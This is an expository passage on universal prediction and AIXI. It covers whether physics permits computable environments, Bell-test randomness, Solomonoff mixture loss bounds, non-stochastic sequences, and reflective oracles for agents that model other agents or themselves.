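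The real universe does not fit this case exactly. In Lloyd's model, more matter comes into view as the universe ages, and the number of operations grows with the square of its age, so no single N is enough for an endless history. Quantum systems can also be in superpositions of their distinguishable states. Perrier (2025) notes in *Quantum AIXI* that describing an arbitrary state of n quantum bits can take a number of bits exponential in n. For 300 quantum bits, 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, which is more bits than Lloyd allows for all the matter in the universe. If the transitions between states are random, the table also has to contain their probabilities, which may be real numbers that no program can compute.

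In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) relies on Lloyd's paper to justify a restricted class of environments. He states that, according to current physics, finite stochastic models are adequate for our universe and therefore for any agent that humans build. An example is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state. Hibbard suggests writing such models as programs with a fixed amount of memory and a source of true random numbers. His agent uses two-part MDL to select a single program from this class.

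The restriction makes the best model computable, unlike the shortest program in general. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), proves that an agent can find the best model in finite time for any finite history, though the search time grows exponentially with the history's length. If the universe's capacity kept growing, as in Lloyd's model, a program with fixed memory would still eventually become too small to model it.

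### Quantum chance and the experiments that certify it

Quantum mechanics is the main reason to doubt that a finite deterministic program prints our percepts. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) describes an experimenter who prepares n silver atoms with their spins up along one axis and measures them along another. Each result is up or down with probability 1/2, so the results form a string of n random-looking bits. If the bits are truly random, like flips of a fair coin, a short program can compute their probabilities, but almost certainly no finite deterministic program can print an endless series of results.

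Statistical tests on such a string cannot rule out that the results were predetermined, because the output of a good pseudo-random generator would also pass. Bell tests provide stronger evidence by comparing the outputs of two separate devices. One common version, based on the CHSH inequality (named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt), works like a game. In each round, one device receives a random bit x and returns a bit a, while the other receives a random bit y and returns a bit b. The devices win if a and b differ when x and y are both 1, or if a and b are equal in any of the other three cases.

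Suppose each device's answers are predetermined and neither device knows what the other received. To win the three cases that require equal answers, both devices must give the same answer whatever they receive, so they lose when x and y are both 1. Predetermined answers therefore win at most 75% of rounds on average, whereas measurements on entangled particles can win about 85%.

*Extensive search of Shannon entropy-based randomness certification protocols* (2025) explains that a result above the classical limit restricts how well anyone could guess the outcomes. It therefore certifies a minimum amount of randomness without assuming anything about how the devices work internally. The best possible CHSH result certifies 1.23 bits per round, according to *Robust self-testing and certified randomness based on chained Bell inequality* (2025), and other tests with two outcomes per device can reach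 the maximum of 2 bits.

The certificate is valid only if the devices do not communicate and the bits x and y are free choices, independent of the devices. Communication is hard to exclude when both devices are on the same chip, and *Quantum Nonlocality and Device-Independent Randomness are Robust to Noisy Signaling Channels* (2026) warns that security claims could be wrong if an assumption is violated. Independence is even harder to establish. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) notes that no experiment can exclude superdeterminism, the possibility that common causes from before the experiment correlate the chosen settings.

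Experimenters can weaken the independence assumption but cannot drop it. *Self-testing with untrusted random number generators* (2026) studies self-tests, which identify a quantum state from the test results alone. Self-tests based on an ordinary Bell score fail if the settings depend even slightly on the devices, but others, based on outcomes that should never occur, work even when the settings are only slightly independent of the devices.

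A deterministic program for the whole universe would violate this assumption, since it would compute x and y as well as a and b, and so could produce any winning rate, including 85%. Schmidhuber thinks quantum noise might come from a short program of this kind, which computes the positions of electrons light years apart in a way that only looks random to us. Bell tests do not refute this view, but they require the program to coordinate the experimenters' choices with the results. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, instead allows distant particles to influence each other instantly. The tests rule out separate deterministic programs for the two devices if the choices are free and the devices do not communicate.

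If quantum chance is real, the environment can still have a finite program in the stochastic sense. In Perrier's quantum version of AIXI, each environment is a program for a quantum computer. The agent chooses a measurement, the program determines the probability of each outcome, and the measurement changes the environment. An ordinary computer can calculate the same probabilities to any precision. This may take exponentially longer, but complexity measures a program's length, not its running time.

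### The digits of the initial state

Classical physics may also lack a finite deterministic program, because the program has to include the initial state. Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, illustrates this with a system whose state is a number x between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. If x represents the weather, with rain when x is below 1/2 and sun otherwise, the weather on day n depends only on the nth binary digit of the initial x.

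The rule fits on one line, but the digits of almost every real number are as patternless as coin flips, so if x is a typical real number, no finite program can print the weather. Gisin holds that all but the simplest classical systems are chaotic in this way. Exceptions include a single planet orbiting its sun, where the distant digits of the initial state never matter.

Gisin denies that x has all these digits. A single real number could encode the answers to every yes-or-no question that anyone could ask in any human language, and he thinks it absurd that a marble's position could contain so much information. If a cubic centimetre can hold only finite information, three real numbers cannot be the true coordinates of the marble's centre. He therefore keeps the equations of classical mechanics but replaces real numbers with ones whose distant digits do not yet have values. His version makes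 the same predictions as the standard theory, but chaotic systems in it are truly random. *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) describes the claim that real numbers describe the world as a strong assumption.

*Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020) responds by distinguishing a thing from its representation. One could accept that a cubic centimetre can store only finitely many bits about the marble and still hold that the marble has an exact position. Gisin's premise about information is also compatible with determinism, because a computable number contains only finite information but all its digits have definite values. If x were π − 3, for example, a short program would generate the weather for all future times. To conclude that chaotic systems are random, Gisin must also assume that the later digits of physical quantities are not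 computed from a finite seed.

The dispute makes little difference to complexity. Gisin himself points out that any indeterministic theory becomes deterministic if we move all the chance into the initial conditions. Bohmian mechanics does this, using random initial positions to reproduce the quantum statistics. Whether the digits of x existed from the start or appear day by day, no finite program prints them, but a short program assigns rain a probability of 1/2 on each day. The mixture's forecasts converge to that probability. A forecaster who knew every digit of x would do far better, and the mixture's redundancy relative to that forecaster would grow linearly, as it does when an environment's rule is replaced by a new arbitrary one every thousand steps.

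This reasoning requires a computable distribution from which x is a typical draw, but the distribution doesn't have to be uniform. Gisin mentions a number whose even-numbered digits copy those of π and whose odd-numbered digits come from coin tosses. A short program gives the right probabilities for this number too.

### Locating the observer

A universe may have a short program even if the percepts of an observer inside it do not. Tegmark suggests that ours is like this. He assumes that the universe's wave function was simple shortly after the Big Bang. He also assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function always follows the Schrödinger equation and doesn't collapse when someone makes a measurement. The uncertainty principle requires tiny differences in the early distribution of matter to exist in superposition. Gravity then amplified them, so that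 the Earth formed in one place in some branches and a metre further north in others.

A program that encodes the initial wave function and the equation describes all of these branches together. Describing only one branch takes far more information, just as a typical number between 0 and 1 takes more information to describe than the whole interval. Schmidhuber similarly argues that a short program can run all computable universes, while a program that runs only one noisy universe would usually have to be much longer. The short program gives every second step to the first universe, every second remaining step to the next, and so on.

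*Is the Universe Really So Simple?* replies to Tegmark that the real question is whether science deals with the information in the whole universe or with the information that observers perceive in a single branch. The theory of universal agents must deal with the latter, because its guarantees concern the percepts that one agent receives.

Hutter's theory counts the missing information. His "complete" theory of everything consists of a program that generates the universe and a second program that extracts the observer's percepts from it, and he compares theories by the combined length of the two. Locating yourself takes surprisingly few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes another 3, and choosing one person from seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, much less than even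 his lower guess of 16,000 bits for the laws. By this measure, it cost only three bits to demote the Earth from the centre of the world to one of eight planets. (A commenter on *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* thinks that merely locating a camera would take hundreds of bits, which would still be few compared with the laws.)

These bits are a one-time cost, but quantum branches add to it indefinitely. After each measurement with two equally likely results, the second program needs one more bit to specify which branch the observer is in. For results that are not equally likely, the cost is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the result. Hutter's formula for a world with real chance gives the same total:

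Length(Q) + Length(S) − log₂ P(o)

Here Q is the program for the universe's probabilities, S is the program for the observer's perceptions, and P(o) is the probability they assign to what the observer has seen. After a million measurements of spin, both approaches require a million bits in addition to the fixed programs. Under many worlds, those bits describe the observer's location instead of noise.

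A single universe can have the same effect if it is large enough to contain regions with every possible arrangement of matter. Each new fact about our surroundings then narrows down which region we are in, so the number of bits needed to specify our location grows with our history. In the extreme case, specifying our location takes as many bits as describing our surroundings, as in the sequence of binary numbers.

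An agent in a branching world also needs the probability of finding itself in each branch, and the program for the wave function does not directly give them. Hugh Everett, who originated the many-worlds interpretation, argued that almost all observers would see the usual quantum frequencies. Tegmark acknowledges that parts of this argument are controversial. If the argument fails, one can add the standard rule for quantum probabilities, which is short.

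### Which claim each view supports

The table applies to an observer whose history has no end.

| View of the physical world | Does a finite program print the observer's percepts? | Does a finite program compute their probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete states, with a computable rule and initial state | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic but chaotic laws, with a typical real-valued initial state | No | Yes, if the distribution of initial states is computable |
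| Real quantum chance | No | Yes, if the laws, constants and initial state are computable |
| Many worlds | No, although one may generate all the branches together | Yes, under the same conditions and with a rule for weighting branches |
| A constant of nature that no program can calculate | Generally no | Only approximately |

The known laws are therefore much better evidence that the probabilities of percepts are computable than that the stream of percepts itself is. Every "yes" in the last column also assumes that a machine can simulate the true laws. That assumption would be false in a world that contained, for example, a device for solving the halting problem. Hutter lists the computability of the world as one of his theory's assumptions.

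The last row could describe our world even if the laws are otherwise simple. The standard model has about 20 constants that physicists have to measure, and nobody knows whether a program could calculate them all. Hutter replies that measurements have finite accuracy, so a theory needs only finitely many digits of each constant. This is true at any given time, but the number of digits needed grows with the number of observations. At ½ log₂ n bits per constant, 20 constants take about 400 bits after a trillion observations and about 800 after 10^24. If no program could calculate them all, the exact probabilities would have infinite complexity, but a predictor would still have lost very little after either number of observations.

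## Prediction when the environment is not computable

If no program computes an environment's probabilities, the environment has zero weight in the Bayes mixture and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Another guarantee still holds for every sequence, whatever produced it, because it compares the mixture with other forecasters instead of with the true environment.

### Hypotheses as methods of prediction

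A probability distribution over histories gives a forecast for each next symbol. Conversely, any forecasting method assigns each history a probability, which is the product of its successive forecasts. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) uses this correspondence to reinterpret the mixture. On the usual reading, each hypothesis is a possible source of the data and its weight expresses a degree of belief. Sterkenburg instead treats each hypothesis as a competing prediction method. The mixture then pools the methods' forecasts and gives more influence to those that have predicted well, and nobody has to believe that any of them is the true source. Solomonoff's 1964 paper already included a similar proposal, a weighted mean over "all possible probability evaluation methods".

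A false hypothesis can still be useful for prediction. Suppose rainy days tend to come in spells, but every method in the pool treats the days as independent. All of them are wrong, but one that always gives rain a probability of 0.3 may be quite useful in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

The guarantee uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to the symbol that appeared. A probability of 1/4 therefore costs 2 bits. Let p be any computable method of prediction, and let p(x_1:n) be the product of its forecasts for the symbols that appeared. Its total loss is −log₂ p(x_1:n). The mixture contains p, so by dominance ξ(x_1:n) ≥ 2^(−K(p)) · p(x_1:n). Taking logarithms gives

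−log₂ ξ(x_1:n) ≤ −log₂ p(x_1:n) + K(p)

The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. The universal prior M satisfies the same inequality with an additional constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. If a 1,000-bit method loses 600,000 bits over a million days, the mixture loses at most 601,000, which is at most 0.001 bits per day more than the method. No computable predictor can match this guarantee, because for each one there is a computable sequence that makes all its guesses wrong.

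The inequality limits only the difference between totals, so two forecasters with nearly equal totals can keep disagreeing. Sterkenburg proves that this happens even between versions of M. For every universal machine, there is a second universal machine and a sequence on which the forecasts of the two machines' versions of M never converge.

Hutter applies the inequality to a coin whose bias no program can calculate. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, has a short program and works for any bias. It corresponds to a uniform prior over all biases, so its expected excess log loss grows logarithmically with the number of flips. If the program takes 100 bits, M's expected excess is at most 69.3 nats higher than the rule's. For a bias near 0.3, this limits M's excess to about 76 nats after a million flips and 80 after a billion. Hutter concludes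 that M does at least as well as any computable mixture, apart from a constant, even in environments that are not computable. However, the inequality does not guarantee that M does well if no computable predictor does.

### Berry's paradox and the alien's device

A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program will ever halt, which no program can do in general. In the email list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Wei Dai (2009) sees no reason to assume that the universe contains no such device. He had hoped to find a broader prior that allowed for one, but then found an argument that no prior can be truly universal.

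The argument adapts Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in a given number of words". For any probability distribution P over the integers, let x be the smallest integer with P(x) below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Since x has a one-line description, a prior that favours short descriptions ought to give it a reasonable probability, but P by definition gives it less than 1/3^^^3.

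Dai gives a version based on dominance, because one might reply that description length need not be the only thing that matters. For each n, let x_n be the smallest integer with P(x_n) < 1/3^^^n. Define a second distribution P′ that gives x_n the probability 1/3^n and is proportional to P everywhere else. The ratio P′(x_n)/P(x_n) exceeds 3^^^n/3^n, which grows without bound, so P does not dominate P′. Defining P′ may require a more expressive language than defining P, but the same construction then applies to P′.

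*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds an argument from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define its own truths. Suppose we base the prior on descriptions in some powerful logic instead of on programs, and an alien offers us a device that decides the truth of any statement in that logic. The logic cannot describe the device, so the prior assigns the alien's claim a probability of zero, while most people would give it a small positive probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, objected that the device could not consistently answer questions about its own answers. The reply was that the device only has to decide statements in the logic, which is too weak to describe the device.

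Yudkowsky's main answer in the email discussion is that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable distribution someone might use to predict the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. People who believe in a halting oracle still have to reason from that belief to forecasts, and if their reasoning is computable, the mixture contains it. Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat M in a prediction game, whatever the human believed about physics.

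He then asked about a human who thinks with a device that uses uncomputable physics. If the device's answers appear in the history, a method that bases its forecasts on them is computable, so the inequality covers it, but not a reasoner who has the device in his head and shares none of its answers. Another participant, Abram Demski, pointed out that Yudkowsky's answer does not single out M, since other uncomputable distributions dominate it. M has the advantage that a program can approximate it from below, but Berry's paradox is not a reason to prefer M to those distributions.

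### Wrong guesses and losing bets

Two predictors can have nearly the same log loss and still differ greatly in how many symbols they guess correctly. Dai imagines an opponent with a hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any Turing machine, who computes which symbol M gives the higher probability and then presents the other one, so M guesses wrong at every step. A program that always guesses 0 is right whenever M guesses 1, which happens infinitely often, so its lead over M in correct guesses grows without limit.

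Yudkowsky replied that M's forecasts would approach 50%, so its log loss would exceed that of a fair-coin forecaster by only a finite amount. The fair-coin forecaster loses exactly one bit per step. If its program takes 20 bits, the inequality implies that M's probabilities for the true symbol can fall short of 1/2 by a total of at most 6.9 over all time. The sequence must also contain nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, since otherwise a biased-coin forecaster's log loss would be lower than M's by more than a constant. After a million steps, the program that always guesses 0 has therefore been right about 500,000 times, while M has never been right.

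M scores poorly because of the rule that turns its forecasts into guesses. A guesser who picks each symbol at random with M's probabilities makes at most about 500,007 errors on average, because the opponent can foresee the probabilities but not which symbol the guesser will pick. Sterkenburg notes that a general guarantee for other kinds of loss, where one is possible, requires updating the weights differently.

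Yudkowsky asked for an example without a superintelligent opponent. Dai's example uses the busy beaver numbers, where BB(k) is the largest number that a program of at most k bits can print before halting. These numbers eventually outgrow every computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones, a 0, BB(2) ones, a 0, BB(4) ones, a 0, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 gives a reward of 1 if a 0 appears, while a bet on 1 gives a reward of 2^(−100) whatever happens.

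After the first few runs, a human who understands the sequence always bets on 1, because the next 0 is so far away that the tiny payments collected before it add up to far more than 1. M, however, gives a probability above 2^(−100) to a 0 at points that are easy to describe, such as after twice as many ones as in the last run, or the square of that number. An agent that relies on M bets on 0 at these points and gets nothing. Each mistake costs only 2^(−100), but there are more of them in every run, so the total loss has no limit.

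The inequality still holds here. The difference between a probability slightly above 2^(−100) and one slightly below it hardly affects the log loss, but it reverses the bet. Dai argues more broadly that an agent may be able to prove that one option is better than another without calculating the expected value of either. Matching every computable forecast therefore doesn't guarantee matching every computable way of making decisions. The practical effect in this example is negligible, since the runs soon become longer than any agent's lifetime.

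### Random sources, oracles and paired stones

*An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* argues that M cannot reliably distinguish a source of truly random numbers from a halting oracle. No finite program prints the output of either, although a random source may well exist and a halting oracle is much less plausible. Commenters replied that M handles random sources by reading random bits as input. The post's author answered that the difficulty remains for a sequence that looks patternless to any computer but has a simple definition in terms of an oracle.

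Whether M can tell the two apart depends on how the oracle presents its answers. Suppose it lists, in order, whether each of the first n programs halts. If we know how many of them halt, we can run all n in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. A program for the list needs only n and this count, which take about 50 bits in total for n near a million. M's total log loss on the million answers is at most about 50 bits plus a constant, compared with about a million bits for coin flips. The same bound applies to the number of errors, even though no finite program prints the infinite list.

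The complaint is correct for the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts when fed random bits. Its first n binary digits are enough to determine which programs up to n bits long halt, and they are incompressible. M loses about one bit per digit, as it would on a fair coin. Someone convinced that an object in the sky is displaying these digits can do no better, because knowing what the digits are supposed to be does not make the next one computable.

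Coin flips cannot replace an oracle. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* proves that a randomised machine has a positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence only if the sequence is computable. Its 2010 text credits the result to de Leeuw, Moore, Shapiro and Shannon. One could base the prior on a machine with a halting oracle, as the post suggests. A commenter replied that testing a hypothesis takes computation, so such a prior would suit only agents that can themselves use an oracle.

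Another commenter describes magic stones that unpredictably flash or stay dark each time someone taps them. If you break a stone in two, both halves produce the same endless sequence. People conclude that the halves share a hidden source of random bits. The commenter imagines an AI based on Solomonoff induction that has to add a bit to its model for every tap. The AI decides that the first half to be tapped transmits its flashes to the second, and it keeps trying to build a faster-than-light communicator.

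M can make these predictions without difficulty. A short program gives each new flash a probability of 1/2, stores it, and predicts that the other half will repeat it. If this program is 50 bits long, then after a million taps on each half, M's total loss is at most 50 bits more than the unavoidable million. The same reasoning applies if the flashes come from an uncomputable sequence. M learns to predict one half from the other, even though none of its hypotheses specifies the sequence that both halves share.

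The surviving program only stores a bit and uses it again, so it can be interpreted as describing either a transmission or a common source. The AI's hopes for a communicator depend on the further hypothesis that someone can control which bit is sent, and experiments could refute any particular version of that hypothesis. The example shows that good predictions need not supply the explanation a physicist would want, though it does not show that M predicts badly.

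The defence shows only that M does well relative to computable forecasters. On the digits of Chaitin's constant, M does as well as every computable forecaster because they all fail, while a hypercomputer could predict every digit. M meets the aim of doing as well as any reasoner we could build with ordinary computers, but in such a world it might still predict poorly.

### Sequences that are random for no computable distribution

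A sequence is random for a probability distribution if it passes every statistical test of that distribution that a computer could carry out. Equivalently, M's total log loss never falls more than a constant below the distribution's, since a larger gap would mean the sequence has a pattern that the distribution does not account for. The flips of a fair coin are almost certainly random for the fair-coin distribution. A computable sequence is random for the distribution that gives it probability 1.

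*On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) applies the term "stochastic" to single sequences rather than environments. A sequence is stochastic if it is random for some computable distribution, and non-stochastic otherwise. On a non-stochastic sequence, M's lead over every computable forecaster eventually exceeds any constant.

A randomised algorithm can produce such sequences without an oracle. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) presents a theorem by Vladimir V'yugin that, for any δ between 0 and 1, some randomised algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing an uncomputable sequence from which no program can extract a random one. Such a sequence must be non-stochastic, because a program can extract fair coin flips from any uncomputable sequence that is random for a computable distribution.

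The algorithm works only because it sometimes gets stuck and prints nothing more. If it were certain to print forever, a program could compute the probabilities of its output, and the output would almost certainly be random with respect to those probabilities. In the proof, the algorithm monitors programs that might extract random bits. It holds back part of the probability until the program it is monitoring prints more. If the program never does, that part is lost, but the construction keeps the total loss below δ.

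V'yugin's theorem gives a substantive reason to include semimeasures in the mixture. Let λ(x) be the probability that the algorithm's output begins with x, and let μ be the distribution of its output given that it never gets stuck. No program computes μ, or even approximates it from below. But λ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the mixture contains it, and λ(x) ≥ (1 − δ) · μ(x). By dominance, the mixture's expected excess log loss relative to μ is at most

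K(λ) · ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − δ))

With K(λ) = 1,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the limit is 693.16, of which the chance of getting stuck accounts for only 0.01. The mixture's forecasts therefore converge to those of μ, even though μ belongs in the "no program" row of the table of four positions. This is possible because a finite program with access to coin flips generates the data if it doesn't get stuck.

Levin originally added semimeasures for a technical reason. As Hutter explains, no program can list all the computable distributions without including others. Sterkenburg finds it odd to treat a semimeasure as a source of data, because it is unclear what a positive probability of no next symbol would mean. He prefers to read the theory as assuming that the data come from a computable distribution. *Degrees of randomized computability* (2021) follows Levin in treating combinations of random and algorithmic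 processes as the most general way to generate data. On that view, a machine that may get stuck is an ordinary source, and restricting the class to computable distributions would exclude some of its possible outputs.

Other constructions support the same point. *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* describes a machine that almost certainly produces the flips of a biased coin whose bias is non-stochastic. The paper concludes that the Bayesian approach does not cover every meaningful case. This does little harm to a forecaster, since Laplace's rule still falls behind only logarithmically. The randomised algorithm in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) is worse for forecasters. With probability as close to one as desired, it produces a sequence in which, for every computable deterministic forecaster, a computable rule selects a subsequence that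 the forecaster cannot learn.

Finite strings of this kind are much harder to produce. A string is (α, β)-stochastic if it is typical, to within β bits, of some model that takes at most α bits to describe. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) proves that a simple randomised machine has a negligible chance of producing a string that is far from stochastic, and that all such strings contain much information about the halting problem. According to *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)* (2019), a randomised machine can still print an endless sequence with infinitely many non-stochastic beginnings, but only if α and β grow with the length of the string in a way that no program can compute. An observer with a finite record is therefore unlikely to notice anything unusual.

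Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, finds that this rarity can depend on what counts as a model. He considers finite objects without any given structure, such as a length, and asks how likely a universal machine is to produce a non-stochastic one. If models are finite sets, this probability falls more slowly as α grows than any computable function that tends to zero, including 1/log log α. If models are probability distributions, it is at most about 2^(−α + K(α)), provided β is not too small. For α = 100, that is roughly 2^(−88), up to a constant factor. Vovk attributes the difference to the fact that the complexity of a typical member of a simple finite set is itself easy to describe, while that of a typical draw from a simple distribution need not be. The bound for distributions is more relevant here because the environments in universal agent theory are probability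 distributions.

### Why the defence does not extend to action

The guarantee for predictors also applies to an agent's forecasts. For any sequence of actions, the mixture's total log loss on the percepts is at most a constant more than that of any computable forecaster that sees the same actions and percepts. AIXI therefore predicts the results of its own actions about as well as any computable forecaster could, even in an uncomputable environment.

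This does not mean that it earns as much reward. Unlike two forecasters watching the same sequence, two policies usually produce different histories. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next flash of one of the paired stones. It can tap the other stone in the pair first, but this reduces its reward by 0.1. A policy that always does so and copies the result earns 0.9 per round, while guessing earns 0.5 on average. If AIXI gives the pairing too little weight to justify losing reward to test it, it keeps guessing. Its forecasts of 1/2 are as good as possible given what it has seen, but after a million rounds it has earned about 400,000 less than the policy that taps first.

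An agent cannot reliably pool policies as the mixture pools predictors, giving more weight to those that have earned more, because it sees only the rewards of the policy it is following, and the policies it tries later start from wherever the earlier ones left it. Pooling can fail even with two computable policies. Suppose one always goes left and the other always goes right, and the first move fixes every later reward at 0 or 1. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected loss over m steps is (1 − q) · m when left is the good choice and q · m when right is. One of these is at least m/2, so after a million steps the agent may be 500,000 units of reward behind the better policy on average. For forecasts, the corresponding gap with two equally weighted methods is never more than one bit.

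Some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, don't affect the percepts. The history is then the same under every policy, so the agent can work out the reward each would have received. By randomising its choices and updating the weights in a suitable way, it can keep its average loss close to that of the best policy in a finite pool, even against an opponent like Dai's. When actions affect what happens next, a comparable guarantee needs a further condition, such as recoverability, which limits the lasting damage from trying the wrong policy.

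## Environments that contain the agent or exceed its capacity

Even if the laws of physics are computable, an agent may have no correct hypothesis about its environment, because the environment can include other agents like itself. A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers, so none of those environments can contain an equally powerful agent. Real agents also have limited memory and time, so they may be unable to find or store a program for their environment even when a short one exists.

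### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about another AIXI

A program can approximate the mixture ξ from below, but AIXI's actions are harder to compute. Choosing between two actions requires knowing which has the higher value, and a program can only estimate the values. If they are equal or very close, the order of the estimates may keep switching, so the program's choice never stabilizes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program's successive guesses converge to the right answer, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. AIXI is limit computable only if it may take any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

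When one AIXI's percepts depend on another AIXI's actions, the first AIXI's environment is not lower semicomputable. It therefore has zero weight in ξ, and the convergence theorem does not apply. A computable world contains no actual AIXI, but agents with much simpler beliefs have the same problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents either cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each agent considers only policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other agent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights an agent gives these policies, its best reply is to cooperate until the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect,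 so the best reply is also in the set.

Suppose the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. With some payoffs and discount factors, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and the enlarged set does not contain that policy. Adding it would give the other agent a new possibility to consider, so that agent's best reply might then fall outside the first agent's set, and so on. The class therefore has to contain, from the start, the best replies of agents who reason with it.

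In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to give each agent a prior that assigns some weight to how the other agents really behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian agents who meet this condition, in a repeated game whose rules they know, end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

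A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question specifies a program, an input and a fraction p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

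The oracle may randomise its answer when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold, and this prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would then never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would then always output 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

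Earlier work had proved that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues prove that one of them is limit computable. Their program lists all the questions. At stage k it searches for a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The table must refine the one from the previous stage and remain consistent when the program runs the machines for k steps. If there is no such table, the program goes back and changes an earlier one. The number of possible tables is finite at every stage (about 10^30 at stage 10), so the program returns to each stage only finitely often and its answers converge.

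A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. It may give any answer about a machine that never outputs anything, so its answers cannot be used to determine which machines halt.

Leike and colleagues then define the agent's class as all environments that a randomised machine with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute. The class includes all computable stochastic environments, the Bayes mixture over the class itself, and environments inhabited by agents that plan with this mixture.

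The oracle also removes the difficulty with ties. To choose between actions α and β, the agent queries the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V is the value of each action. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, this probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer that it exceeds 1/2, and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal.

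The prediction guarantees apply again in this larger class. Meulemans and colleagues confirm that the bound on total loss is still proportional to the environment's complexity, now measured as the length of the shortest program for it that may consult the oracle. An environment with no finite program in one language can therefore have one in a more powerful language.

### What the repair does for action

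Leike and colleagues show that agents who know the game and each other's policies can all have optimal policies at once, even though the definition is circular, with each agent's optimal policy depending on the others' policies. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, and they are limit computable if the game is computable.

Agents that have to learn the game may behave badly even when their class contains the true environment. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first earns 1 if the sides match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. Leike and colleagues give each agent a dogmatic prior that discourages any departure from one particular policy. The first agent then repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, although either could earn 1 in every round by responding correctly to the other. This does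 not contradict Kalai and Lehrer, since neither agent knows which game it is playing.

Thompson sampling does better because it keeps exploring. If every agent uses it, the probability that each agent's policy is within a chosen margin of its best reply tends to one in any computable game, known or unknown. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise in play. Leike adds that this result does not imply cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting forever is also an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends these results and uses the same class to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

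### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who influences the game but is not part of it. A physical agent is part of its world, and the same laws govern its computations and its percepts.

The most direct way to model an environment that contains the agent is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. The paper studies this approach and calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. But joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of these programs, so its hypothesis class doesn't include its own behaviour. The paper therefore examines what happens under the worst possible sequence of actions.

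The joint mixture can fail even in a trivial environment, where each percept copies the last action. AIXI's usual mixture receives the actions as input, so a short program describes this environment and the total error is finite for every sequence of actions. The joint mixture also has to predict the actions. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

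Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to one corrects this failure. The rescaled forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. The original mixture's missing probability therefore went to the possibility that the output stops, not to the wrong percept. The convergence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved for repeated bits also requires this rescaling. It is unknown whether rescaling also works for stochastic environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences of actions that cause the failure.

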